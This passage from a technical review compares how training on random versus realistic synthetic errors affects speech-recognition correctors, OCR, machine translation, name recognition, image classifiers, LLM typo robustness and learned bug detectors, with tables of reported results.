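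Koch and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the comparison isn't quite fair because they had added several kinds of noise to the simulated errors to make them more varied. Without that noise, a similar corrector scored 4.29 on the hard part, which is still far better than 5.06 but no better than the language model.

The random substitutions were also very crude. They never added or dropped a word, and they replaced "thought" with "fought" no more often than with any other word in the vocabulary. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that much better patterns are possible. Drawing replacements from a list of similar-sounding words might close a good part of the gap, but they did not test this.

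Koch and colleagues also didn't go on to train their random corrector on recognition errors, as developers normally would. In *Error Correction in ASR using Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Dutta, Jain and colleagues (2022) started with BART, a network pre-trained to restore damaged text, and fine-tuned it on errors that a recogniser could plausibly make. They did not expect the generic damage to be enough alone. Koch and colleagues' result supports that expectation, but doesn't show whether random errors are a good first stage of training, as they are in grammar correction.

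### Random substitutions on top of recognition errors

Random errors turned out to be useful as an addition. Koch and colleagues took a corrector trained on simulated errors and replaced a fixed share of the word pieces in its training transcripts at random. They used a better recogniser here, with error rates of 2.03 on the easy part and 4.44 on the hard part before correction:

| Word pieces replaced | Easy part, corrector alone | Easy part, corrector and recogniser | Hard part, corrector and recogniser |
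|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | 1.84 | 4.00 |
| 5% | 2.07 | 1.77 | 3.83 |
| 10% | 2.16 | 1.76 | 3.79 |
| 20% | 2.35 | 1.80 | 3.79 |
| 30% | 2.44 | 1.80 | 3.82 |

In the last two columns, the program picks the candidate sentence with the best weighted total of the corrector's score and the recogniser's score for how well the sentence matches the recording. The corrector also receives several of the recogniser's transcripts instead of only the best one.

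The gain of about 0.2 points on the hard part is small but probably real, since repeating the training from different random starting points changed the results by no more than 0.06. The table also shows that a high rate of random errors isn't harmful in itself, so the corrector trained only on random errors probably did so badly because those errors didn't resemble the recogniser's mistakes.

The second column shows the over-correction that the noisy-channel formula predicts when training data contains too many errors. The more random errors the training data contained, the more the corrector damaged transcripts that were already nearly perfect. Scoring the candidates against the recording removed this problem. Koch and colleagues found that such scoring helped mainly by drastically reducing newly introduced errors. Results for the corrector alone are less reliable because a few sentences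 can make them much worse. In one case, the corrector invented text in four sentences, which raised the error rate on the whole hard part by 0.35 points.

Unlike a spelling corrector, a speech recognition corrector can check the text against a recording. This may be why speech recognition correctors tolerate, and even benefit from, unrealistically high error rates in training. Koch and colleagues' best correctors were trained on transcripts with 10 to 20% of the words wrong, two to four times the recogniser's error rate on the hard part of the real speech.

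### Does it matter how realistic the extra errors are?

Koch and colleagues also produced extra errors with the recogniser by hiding parts of the sound, switching off random parts of the network, or using a version from early in its training. These errors should resemble real recognition errors more closely than random substitutions do. However, the error rates on the hard part were 3.76, 3.78 and 3.87, about the same as the 3.79 from random substitutions. Once the corrector had a base of simulated errors, the realism of the additional ones made little difference.

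More errors of some kind were needed because synthetic speech is too easy to recognise. The better recogniser of Koch and colleagues got only about 2% of the words wrong on it. Gu and colleagues had the same trouble with Tacotron, a high-quality synthesiser with a single voice. They trained correctors on speech from three synthesisers and in each case also replaced 10% of the characters in the transcripts at random. The middle column gives the error rate of another recogniser, Whisper-small, on the synthetic speech, as a measure of how hard it was to understand. The last column gives the error rate on the hard part of LibriSpeech's development set, which was 5.5 before correction:

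| Synthesiser | Whisper's errors on its speech | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tacotron | 6 | 4.8 |
| YourTTS | 10 | 3.8 |
| RichTTS | 12 | 3.6 |

All three correctors trained on the same rate of random errors, but these did not make up for the recognition errors missing from Tacotron's training data because its speech was clear. Tacotron's single voice is probably not the main reason for the shortfall. When Gu and colleagues limited RichTTS to one speaker in a separate experiment, the result was 4.1, the same as with 1,000 speakers.

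Synthetic speech is apparently realistic enough for training a corrector. Gu and colleagues trained one corrector on transcripts of about 60,000 hours of real recordings and another on transcripts of synthetic speech of the same sentences. The corrector trained on real recordings did better on the easy part of the development set (1.5 against 1.7, where lower is better), while the one trained on synthetic speech did better on the hard part (3.7 against 4.1).

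Training a corrector on real recordings can work much worse than training it on synthetic speech if there are too few recordings. Koch and colleagues trained a corrector only on the 960 hours of speech used to train the recogniser. It overfitted, and the error rate on the hard part rose from 4.44 to 5.11, while a corrector trained only on synthetic speech lowered it to 4.17. A recogniser makes few mistakes on recordings it was trained on, and the 960 hours contain only about a hundredth as much text as the synthetic corpus.

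### A recogniser in unfamiliar territory

LibriSpeech is a comfortable test because both the recogniser and the corrector trained on similar books. Ghosh, Rasooli and colleagues (2024), in *Failing Forward*, studied what happens when the subject and the speakers change. Their main example is a recogniser trained on LibriSpeech that has to transcribe VoxPopuli, recordings of speeches in the European Parliament. Their method, DARAG, needs only 100 recordings from the new domain, without transcripts:

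1. The recogniser transcribes the 100 recordings, mistakes included.
2. Llama 2 reads some of these transcripts and writes new sentences in the same style.
3. A synthesiser reads the new sentences in voices cloned from the recordings.
4. The recogniser transcribes this synthetic speech, which gives pairs of faulty and correct text.
5. The researchers add these pairs to pairs from the recogniser's own training data and fine-tune Llama 2 on them as a corrector.

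The corrector receives the recogniser's five best transcripts. It also receives the five names most similar to the best transcript from a stored list, because a language model can't guess the spelling of a name it has never seen. The results on VoxPopuli were:

| Correction | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9 |
| Ordinary corrector, trained on LibriSpeech pairs | 14.5 |
| Ordinary corrector with stored names | 12.1 |
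| Corrector with simulated errors, without stored names | 9.8 |
| DARAG (simulated errors and stored names) | 10.0 |
| Corrector trained on pairs from real VoxPopuli speech | 6.9 |

Adding names to the simulated errors made the result slightly worse, so the simulated errors account for the whole improvement here. DARAG closed about 60% of the gap between the ordinary corrector and the corrector trained on real speech from the new domain.

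Ghosh and colleagues conclude that correctors can't handle types of error that were missing from their training data. They give examples of how the LibriSpeech recogniser makes different kinds of error on different datasets. On its own training data it wrote "bran" for "brawn", while on VoxPopuli it wrote "spygware" for "spyware" and "possess" for "access".

This is plausible and fits the poor results for unseen edit pairs in Chinese spelling. But the LibriSpeech corrector differed from the better ones in two other ways. It had never been trained on political speeches, so it had learned less about which words are likely in them. It was also trained on few errors, because the recogniser got only 2.2% of the words wrong on its own training recordings. DARAG changes all three factors at once. A proper control would insert random errors into the sentences that Llama 2 wrote, at the recogniser's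 error rate. Ghosh and colleagues did not run one, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gain comes from realistic errors.

The closest Ghosh and colleagues come is an experiment without voice cloning, in which a synthesiser read the same kind of sentences in voices unrelated to the new domain. The error rate on VoxPopuli was 12.2 without cloning and 10.0 with it. In the opposite direction, with a recogniser trained on VoxPopuli and tested on the hard part of LibriSpeech, it was 14.5 without cloning and 11.9 with it, so correction without cloning was worse than no correction at all (13.7). The voice therefore matters, presumably because it affects which words the recogniser gets wrong. It could also affect how many words the recogniser gets wrong, which they don't report.

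### When simulated errors did harm

When Ghosh and colleagues used only the synthetic pairs, leaving out those from the recogniser's own training data, correction often raised the error rate on unfamiliar speech. With a recogniser trained on TED talks, for example, the error rate rose from 17.0 to 19.8 on VoxPopuli and from 17.7 to 24.9 on a set of company earnings calls.

Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence that human transcripts remain crucial. But it is odd that pairs from the wrong domain would be crucial when they barely helped on their own. One possible explanation is that these pairs are nearly free of errors, so they teach the corrector to leave text alone, while the synthetic pairs teach it what to change. Koch and colleagues got good results from synthetic speech alone, but they had far more of it, the sentences came from real books, and they scored the corrections against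 the recording.

Correctors also did worse when the simulated errors came from the wrong domain. On the hard part of LibriSpeech, a corrector trained on suitable simulated errors lowered the error rate from 8.4 to 6.4. With simulated errors from other domains, the rate was 6.9 to 7.8. Ghosh and colleagues describe this drop in performance as negligible, but at 7.8 the corrector has lost most of its gain.

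Correction worked with a small sample from the new domain, but 10 recordings were too few. With 10 instead of 100, the error rate on VoxPopuli was 15.2, slightly higher than without correction. It fell to 11.3 with 50 recordings and 9.5 with 500.

The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain because the paper is inconsistent in places. For the LibriSpeech recogniser on earnings calls, it gives an uncorrected error rate of 14.4 in one table and 13.3 in another. It describes the sample from the new domain as at most 50 recordings in one passage and as 100 in another. It attributes the 6.9 in the table above to ordinary correction in one place and to DARAG in another, so it is unclear whether stored names contributed to that result.

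That figure is also surprisingly good, since a recogniser trained on VoxPopuli itself, with its own corrector, reached only 9.4. Ghosh and colleagues think the LibriSpeech recogniser gives the corrector more errors to learn from. Even so, one wouldn't expect a corrector working from poorer transcripts to end up that far ahead, and the result needs independent replication.

### Do one recogniser's errors help correct another's?

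In practice, a company may replace its recogniser every few months, and it would rather not rebuild the corrector each time. Gu and colleagues tested this by applying their corrector to recognisers that had played no part in producing its training errors. On the hard part of LibriSpeech, the error rates were:

| Recogniser | Uncorrected | With language model | With corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (an earlier version supplied the errors) | 5.3 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
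| Conformer | 5.6 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| QuartzNet | 16.9 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| Whisper-small | 7.6 | not tested | 6.1 |
| Whisper-base | 10.9 | not tested | 7.9 |

The corrector improved the output of every recogniser. Most of that improvement could come from having learned how books are written, which would help with any kind of error. The language model has learned this too, so comparing the last two columns is more informative. The corrector left 12% fewer errors than the language model for the recogniser it had trained on, 14% fewer for Conformer and 17% fewer for QuartzNet. Its advantage was no smaller on the other recognisers, which suggests that it did not come from the peculiarities of the one used in training.

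This is a little surprising, because the recognisers that Antonova compared rarely agreed. But Antonova used article titles full of rare names, and an unfamiliar name can be misrecognised in many ways. On ordinary sentences, different recognisers may well confuse the same similar-sounding words.

Gu and colleagues didn't train a corrector on QuartzNet's own errors, so it isn't known whether that would have been better still. Koch and colleagues made this comparison for two recognisers of the same design. One had trained on real speech only, the other on real and synthetic speech. They corrected the output of the second with correctors trained on each recogniser's errors, and measured these error rates on the hard part:

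| Source of the training errors | No extra noise | With extra noise |
|---|---|---|
| The same recogniser | 3.89 | 3.57 |
| The other recogniser | 3.79 | 3.68 |

Neither source of training errors is consistently better, and the differences are barely larger than those between repeated training runs. Koch and colleagues had expected a recogniser's own errors to work best. Two recognisers this similar are an easy test of transfer, but Koch and colleagues also report that their corrector improved the output of a separate recogniser and outperformed a language model on it.

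In *Revisiting ASR Error Correction with Specialized Models*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues extend the claim to three families of recogniser and to various domains. They also report that their corrector outperforms large language models with 15 times as many parameters. The large models had particular trouble with transcripts with few errors, which seems like the over-correction GPT-3.5 showed in Chinese spelling.

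A change of subject matter seems to hurt a corrector's performance more than a change of recogniser. Gu and colleagues' corrector, trained on books, lowered the error rate on TED talks by about 16% and still beat the language model, but Koch and colleagues' corrector did worse than a language model outside its domain. Peyghan and colleagues compare five ways of improving a recogniser's output and rate correction the least robust. When Koch and colleagues trained everything on Loquacious, a more varied collection of speech, the corrector was slightly ahead again, with an overall error rate of 6.26 against 6.44 for the language model and 7.16 without either.

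### Text recognition

The same procedure works for optical character recognition, where Wang and colleagues used drawn text in place of synthetic speech. All the measurements above come from speech, so they are only indirect evidence about scanned text, but they suggest where the difficulties lie.

The main risk with synthetic page images is that they are too clean. OCR software makes few mistakes on freshly drawn text because the text lacks the shadows and covered strokes of real pages. Speech recognisers likewise make few mistakes on Tacotron's speech. A corrector for old newspapers would probably need training images with faded ink and bad paper, just as DARAG needed voices from the new domain.

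Random character replacement might do less harm in OCR than in speech recognition. OCR software often misreads one character at a time, so random replacement will sometimes produce a real error, such as "c" for "e". But it will produce "x" for "e" just as often, and it can't turn "rn" into "m" unless it also deletes characters. Someone with a few hundred corrected pages could count the actual confusions and sample from those, which would correct the error frequencies without rendering any images of text.

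## Does training on artificial noise protect a model from natural noise?

A program that translates "I though that was right" into German has to handle the missing letter but doesn't have to restore it. Researchers who study such models usually call these errors *noise*. Noise is artificial if a program generated it and natural if it comes from people or from a device such as a text recogniser.

Random errors might work better for making a model robust to noise than for training one to correct errors, because Bishop's argument that noise makes a network smoother applies more easily to robustness. But two studies of machine translation reached opposite conclusions about whether random errors help.

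### Two translation studies

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, translated TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their main model reads each word through a network that looks for short patterns of letters, which a typo can easily break. They trained versions of it on four kinds of artificial noise:

- swapping two neighbouring letters ("nosie" for "noise")
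- scrambling all the letters except the first and last ("nisoe")
- scrambling all the letters ("iones")
- replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("noide").

The natural noise came from tables of misspellings built from Wikipedia edits and learners' texts. A program replaced every word that had an entry with one of its misspellings, chosen at random. This changed 40 to 51% of the words in the test.

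The scores below are for the test with natural noise. They are in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a translation overlaps with a human one:

| Training text | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | 16.4 | 13.4 | 9.0 |
| Inner letters scrambled | 18.2 | 14.4 | 9.5 |
| All letters scrambled | 16.6 | 14.5 | 8.1 |
| Keyboard typos | 16.9 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
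| Natural misspellings | 36.0 | 34.6 | 21.6 |

The model trained on clean text scored 42.5, 34.8 and 26.0 on clean text, so the misspellings lowered its scores by about 60%. Training on artificial noise recovered almost none of that loss.

Each model learned to handle the kind of noise it was trained on. The German model trained on fully scrambled words scored 33.6 on scrambled words, while the model trained on clean text scored 1.0. But on keyboard typos, the scrambled-word model scored only 3.0 and the clean-text model scored 6.4. If training on noise mainly made networks smoother in general, the scrambled-word model should have improved on keyboard typos too.

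Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, used the same talks and languages and a similar way of reading words. They left 60% of the words clean and gave 10% each a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap. The natural misspellings, from similar sources, appeared only in the test:

| Language | Words misspelled in the test | Trained on clean text | Trained with random noise |
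|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 2.4% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| German | 9.7% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39.4% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| French | 53.7% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 24.5% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest error rates, training with random noise recovered half of the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. At an error rate of 2.4%, it made almost no difference because there was little to recover. Someone translating reasonably well-spelled text would gain almost nothing from this training, but would also lose little.

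### Why the two studies disagree

The best explanation is that the artificial noise leaves out common kinds of natural error. Belinkov and Bisk's artificial noise never changes the length of a word, so it cannot drop a letter. They examined about 40 of the natural German errors and classed 32% as omissions, such as "erfaren" for "erfahren", and 34% as phonetic. Some of their phonetic examples also drop a letter, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem".

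Karpukhin and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of random edits. These are the German scores at the highest rate of misspellings:

| Random edits in training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| Substitution only | 12.0 |
| Swap only | 14.0 |
| Insertion only | 15.0 |
| Deletion only | 17.4 |
| All except deletion | 15.0 |
| All except insertion | 18.8 |
| All except substitution | 20.2 |
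| All except swap | 23.1 |
| All four | 23.3 |

In the rows with a single kind of edit, only 10% of the words are damaged, so the smaller amount of noise could explain part of their shortfall. But it can't be the main factor, because the other three kinds together did worse than deletion alone, although they presumably damaged three times as many words.

How the noise was mixed with clean text probably matters less. Belinkov and Bisk replaced the whole training text with one fixed, noisy copy, while Karpukhin and colleagues kept most words clean and generated new errors on every pass through the data. When training used only letter swaps, Belinkov and Bisk's swaps in every suitable word lowered the German score by 0.7 points, while Karpukhin and colleagues' swaps in 10% of words raised it by 1.5. The difference is consistent with a small benefit from clean text and fresh errors, although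 the two networks also differ.

The way the natural errors were collected also explains why training on them looked so successful. People made these misspellings, but a program decided where and how often to insert them, so strictly speaking they are simulated errors. Belinkov and Bisk used the same tables of misspellings for training and testing. Their German table has 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or about 3,400 pairs of a word and a misspelling, and they made roughly 1.5 million replacements from it in the training text. The model must have seen nearly every pair in the test many times. Its score of 34.6 therefore shows that it can learn a list of misspellings, but not how well it would handle new ones.

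Belinkov and Bisk's set-up may also explain why training on natural errors lowered the German score on clean text so much, from 34.8 to 25.8. Their program replaced every word that had an entry in the table, so the model hardly ever saw the correct spellings of those words. When they mixed natural errors with scrambled words and keyboard typos, choosing one kind for each sentence, the model scored 31.3 on clean text and 31.6 on natural errors.

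Neither look-up test resembles text as people write it. Karpukhin and colleagues also tested on Reddit posts, with no errors inserted. Random noise in training had no clear effect, changing the score from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They note that misspellings aren't especially common in these posts. The difficulty comes more from new words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "catho" for "catholique", which a single letter edit can't produce. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) reports that imitating the noise typical of social media recovers part of the lost accuracy, as one would expect if protection depends on which kinds of noise the training covers.

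### Random noise against noise fitted to a text recogniser

The translation studies never compared models trained on random and realistic errors using misspellings that were new to both. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2021) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its main task is to find names in news text produced by OCR software and label them as people, places, organisations or other names.

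They turned 10 million sentences into images, using 90 fonts and random distortions, and ran the OCR program Tesseract 4 on them. They then trained a network on the results to turn correct words into misread ones. They compared this learned noise with two simpler kinds. One was equally likely to insert, delete or substitute a letter, and the other based its errors on how often Tesseract confused particular letters.

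The table gives F1 for finding names. The Tesseract 4 test is the hardest of three versions, with 16% of the words misread. Tesseract 3 is an older program that played no part in producing the training noise, and the human misspellings come from look-up tables, including those of Belinkov and Bisk:

| Noise in training | Clean text | Tesseract 4 | Tesseract 3 | Human misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
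| None | 92.5 | 84.7 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| Random edits | 92.4 | 88.0 | 85.6 | 90.8 |
| Counted confusions | 92.6 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 90.8 |
| Learned noise | 92.8 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 90.9 |

Random edits achieved about 70% of the gain from learned noise on Tesseract 4, and essentially all of it on the other two tests. The 1.4-point gap on Tesseract 4 is well outside the variation between repeated runs, which is about 0.2 points. So fitting the noise to the recogniser is worthwhile if the recogniser is known in advance. This may not take much data, since learned noise beat random edits on Tesseract 4 even when the network that produced it had trained on only 1,000 sentence pairs. These conditions are somewhat favourable, though, because the test images were also rendered, with different distortions and backgrounds, rather than scanned from real pages.

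It is less clear why learned noise works better than counted confusions. Namysl and colleagues think it's because real recognition errors cluster. Tesseract reads many sentences perfectly and garbles a few, while both simpler methods give most sentences a moderate number of errors. But the learned noise in the table treats each word separately, so it can't account for a whole passage being badly printed. A version that processed entire sentences could learn this, yet it scored slightly lower on the same test (89.0). The advantage may come instead from modeling which letters Tesseract misreads in which words. Random edits with clustered error rates would have been a useful control.

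The model uses a language model to represent words, and Namysl and colleagues got an even larger improvement by retraining this language model on the misread sentences. Combined with simple random edits in the naming task, this retraining led to scores of 90.1 on Tesseract 4, 87.3 on Tesseract 3 and 91.1 on human misspellings, higher than any row in the table. They didn't retrain the language model on the same sentences without errors, so some of the gain could come from the text itself. Still, it seems that a model already trained on a lot of faulty text may not need carefully fitted noise later.

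Another approach is to correct the text first and leave the model unchanged. On the Tesseract 4 test, the spell checker Hunspell raised F1 only from 84.7 to 85.8, and a neural corrector lowered it to 84.5, even though Namysl and colleagues had added every word of the test to both programs' dictionaries. The neural corrector did especially badly on names. Belinkov and Bisk ran Google's spell checker on misspelled text before Google Translate. In German this raised the score from 18.6 to 25.0, still far below the 38.7 for clean text, and in Czech it lowered the score slightly.

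### The same question in images

Researchers have also tested this in image recognition, where they can distort pictures in many ways without changing what they show. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted pictures into 16 categories. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on noise that slightly changes every pixel's brightness at random, even though the two look much alike to people.

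Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve this. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise, and the networks scored 11 to 14% on the one left out. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scores above 70%.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether training distortions help more when they resemble the test distortion. They trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple image changes and tested them on 15 distortions. They measured similarity as the distance, in a network's internal representation of the altered images, from the test distortion to the closest training example. Error tended to rise with this distance, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 distortions.

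This measure avoids a weakness of the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, which penalises a training set for containing distortions that the test lacks. It also ignores how common the closest example is, which seems right for images. In an experiment that mixed two distortions in training, the error on one stayed low until its share of the mix was almost zero. A picture of a dog shows a dog however common the noise is, so frequency matters much less than it does for a corrector that must choose between two plausible words.

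The gains shrink on unfamiliar distortions. Mintun and colleagues built a new test from distortions that were unlike those in the standard test but similarly difficult. Adding noise to square patches of the training pictures lowered the error rate by 8.8 points on the standard test but by only 1.1 on the new one. A method that combines several simple changes kept more of its advantage, lowering the error rate by 8.9 points on the standard test and 5.3 on the new one.

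All these distortions are artificial, including the ones in the tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial distortions at most weakly predicts robustness to natural differences, meaning those that don't come from editing pixels. Only training on more diverse data helped with several of these natural differences. Another study from the same year disagreed, but Mintun and colleagues suggest that both could be right if one study's artificial distortions were more similar to its natural ones. Training on altered pictures remains one of the main approaches, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

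### Typos and large language models

The translation and naming models above are small and old. Pretraining exposes large language models to huge numbers of real typos, so one might expect the problem to be mostly gone.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters in 12 languages. Their program, MulTypo, simulates typing errors by replacing letters with ones on neighbouring keys, swapping letters only if different hands type them, and putting errors in long words more often than in short ones. People judged about 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 for random edits.

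When 10% of the words had typos, the average score fell by 9.9% for the smallest Gemma model and 3.7% for the largest. Size made no consistent difference among the Qwen models, whose scores fell by 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7%, from smallest to largest. Neither training the models to follow instructions nor putting more worked examples in the prompt made them more robust. Averaged over the Gemma models, scores fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali but rose slightly in English, presumably by chance.

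Zhao and colleagues also compared random edits, simulated typos and real misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history on one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. With 10% of words affected, the scores were:

| Task | Random edits | Real misspellings | Simulated typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 56.3 | 57.7 | 55.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 73.1 | 76.6 |
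| General knowledge | 35.7 | 37.8 | 43.4 |
| School mathematics | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| Translation | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.4 |

They conclude that models handle realistic errors better than random ones, possibly because similar errors occur in the pretraining text. The evidence is good for simulated typos, which did less harm than random edits in 13 of 15 comparisons (five tasks at three error rates), but weak for real misspellings, which did less harm in only 8 of the 15.

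Simulated typos were also less harmful than real misspellings in 13 of the 15 comparisons, so a test that uses only simulated typos may make a model look more robust than it is. However, the Wikipedia data includes some replacements that change the meaning of a sentence, which even a robust model could not undo. MulTypo also never alters numbers or number words. If the other two methods lack this rule, that difference could explain much of the largest gap, which was in mathematics with 70% of words affected. There, the model scored 38.8 with simulated typos, 16.4 with real misspellings and 12.0 with random edits.

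For everyday English, the problem is probably small and shrinking. Even the 10% rate is higher than the 6.8% in Jayanthi and colleagues' learner texts, and the best current models are far larger than any in this study. But a trend within one family of small models is weak evidence about those larger models. The problem seems to remain larger for small models, for languages such as Bengali, and for tasks that need several steps of reasoning. On competition mathematics, Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters generally did worse as typos increased.

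None of these models had extra training on injected errors, so the results don't show whether such training would still help. Building on the experiment with the retrained language model, one could test this by continuing to pretrain three copies of a small model on the same Bengali text, one with real misspellings, one with random edits, and one with no errors.

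## Do detectors trained on injected bugs find real bugs?

One wrong name in a program can make it compute the wrong thing without any error message. Researchers usually train detectors for such bugs on injected ones. *DeepBugs* (2018) reported that bugs seeded through simple code changes yield accurate detectors that also work on real-world bugs. But when Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt ran their best detector on popular Python packages in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (2021), only 19 of 1,000 warnings pointed to real bugs.

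He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, worked out where the performance goes. They studied three kinds of bug in Python functions:

- **Wrong variable.** A function in an image library tests `x_px` in a place where it should test `y_px`.
- **Wrong operator.** A program uses `==` to compare its state with a list of states, when it should use `in` to check whether the list contains the state.
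- **Swapped arguments.** A program passes NumPy's `savetxt` the data first and the file name second, but the function expects the opposite order.

Their program injects a bug by listing every change of the chosen kind that the rules allow in a correct function, then picking one uniformly at random. It can replace a variable only with another local variable available at that point, and an operator only with another from the same group (arithmetic, comparison or Boolean). This is confusion-set replacement, so the injected bugs are random perturbations.

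He and colleagues collected real bugs by searching the version histories of open-source projects for changes in which a developer fixed one of these three kinds of mistake. They used essentially the same rules for the search as for injection, so the injection method could have produced nearly every real bug in their tests. If a detector trained on injected bugs misses the real ones, poor coverage by the injection method isn't the reason.

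### Two separate losses

He and colleagues took CuBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on program code, and fine-tuned it to detect wrong variables. Half of the training functions were correct and half contained an injected bug. They then tested the detector in three steps:

1. On 336 correct functions and 336 with injected bugs, it was close to perfect.
2. When they replaced the injected bugs with 336 real ones, precision fell by 7 points and recall by 56.
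3. When they added enough correct functions to imitate the real base rate, precision fell to 3%.

Recall fell in the second step because the bugs changed. The correct functions stayed the same, so the number of false alarms did too, and precision fell only because the detector found fewer bugs. The third step used the same bugs but far more correct code, so false alarms increased and precision fell sharply.

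A detector trained only on injected bugs had a precision of 3.43% and a recall of 35.42% on the full test, which contains 336 buggy functions and 61,539 correct ones. Precision was this low because correct functions far outnumber buggy ones, so wrongly flagging about 5% of them produced many more false alarms than real detections.

- It found 0.3542 × 336 = 119 bugs.
- At a precision of 3.43%, it must have flagged about 119 / 0.0343 = 3,470 functions, of which about 3,350 were correct.
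- It therefore flagged 3,350 / 61,539 = 5.4% of the correct functions.
- With only 336 correct functions in the test, 5.4% would be 18 false alarms, and precision would be 119 / (119 + 18) = 87%.

The same detector can therefore have a precision of 87% or 3%, depending on how much correct code it checks. If it found all 336 bugs but still flagged 5.4% of correct functions, its precision would be only 9%. Training on more realistic bugs can't make such a detector usable unless it also reduces false alarms.

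### What real bugs add

He and colleagues address the problem by training in two phases. To detect wrong variables, they train first on 147,409 correct functions and the same number with injected bugs, then on 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions. They split the real data by project, so no project appears in both the training and test sets.

They compared this with four other ways of training. The first two columns of figures are percentages, and the last two follow from them:

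| Training | Precision | Recall | Functions flagged | Real bugs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.43 | 35.42 | about 3,470 | 119 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injected and real bugs, mixed in one phase | 5.66 | 24.11 | about 1,430 | 81 |
| Injected bugs, then more injected bugs at the real base rate | 35.59 | 6.25 | 59 | 21 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at the real base rate | 64.79 | 13.69 | 71 | 46 |

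The detector trained only on real bugs classified every function as correct. A few hundred bugs among more than 100,000 correct functions were apparently too few to learn from without training on injected bugs first. For wrong operators, the detector trained only on real bugs reached a precision of 47.7% and a recall of 25.9%, but training on injected bugs first raised these to 52.3% and 44.0%. Injected bugs are useful as a first stage of training, as random errors are in grammar correction.

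Mixing real and injected bugs in one training phase shows that the order of training matters. He et al. think the real bugs were too outnumbered to have much influence. The base rate of bugs may be as important, since more than a third of the functions in the mixture contain one.

The fourth method involves no real bugs, so it isolates the effect of the base rate. It cut false alarms from about 3,350 to 38 compared with training on injected bugs once, but it missed most of the bugs that the simpler detector found.

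The last two methods differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase are injected or real, so comparing them is the best test of realism here. The detector trained on real bugs in that phase found more than twice as many bugs and raised fewer false alarms. The difference was larger for wrong operators, where recall rose from 5.9% to 44.0% and precision from 26.9% to 52.3%. The result was unclear for swapped arguments, where the detector trained on real bugs found 14 bugs with 19 warnings and the other found 19 bugs with 43 warnings.

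Raising the confidence a detector needs before it gives a warning would also make it more cautious. To check whether the second phase does more than that, He and colleagues measured *average precision*, which summarises precision over all possible confidence thresholds. Two-phase training scored three to four times as high as training on injected bugs alone or on the mixture for wrong variables and wrong operators, but had no clear advantage for swapped arguments.

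### Warnings on current code

Bugs are still more common in the test than one would expect in practice. It contains about one buggy function for every 183 correct ones, while He and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly one buggy program for every 2,000 correct ones. At that rate, the precision of the best wrong-variable detector would fall from 65% to about 14%.

He and colleagues therefore also ran their detectors on the latest code of more than 1,000 other projects and checked 100 random warnings of each kind by hand. "Quality issues" are flaws that don't cause wrong behaviour, such as unused variables:

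| Kind of warning | Bugs | Quality issues | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, without unconventional comparisons | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

Half of the wrong-variable detector's warnings were real bugs, much better than the estimate of 14%. That is accurate enough for a programmer to read through the warnings.

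For wrong-operator bugs, some of the jump in recall from 5.9% to 44.0% after training on real bugs may come from the detector memorizing a few corrections that developers make again and again. Most of its warnings concerned comparisons such as `x == None`, where Python programmers conventionally write `x is None`. These comparisons rarely cause trouble, but the detector had learned to flag them because similar corrections were among the real bugs in its training data. When He and colleagues removed such warnings, only 255 of 2,102 remained.

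The swapped-argument detector also depended on familiar functions. It mostly found bugs in calls to Python's standard functions and popular libraries, and most of its false alarms involved project-specific functions, which it had never seen in training.

### Hard bugs and realistic bugs

Allamanis and colleagues tried to improve the injected bugs themselves. Their system, BugLab, trains two networks against each other. A selector chooses which bug to inject into a function, and a detector tries to find and repair it. The detector learns to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong it is, while the selector learns to increase it:

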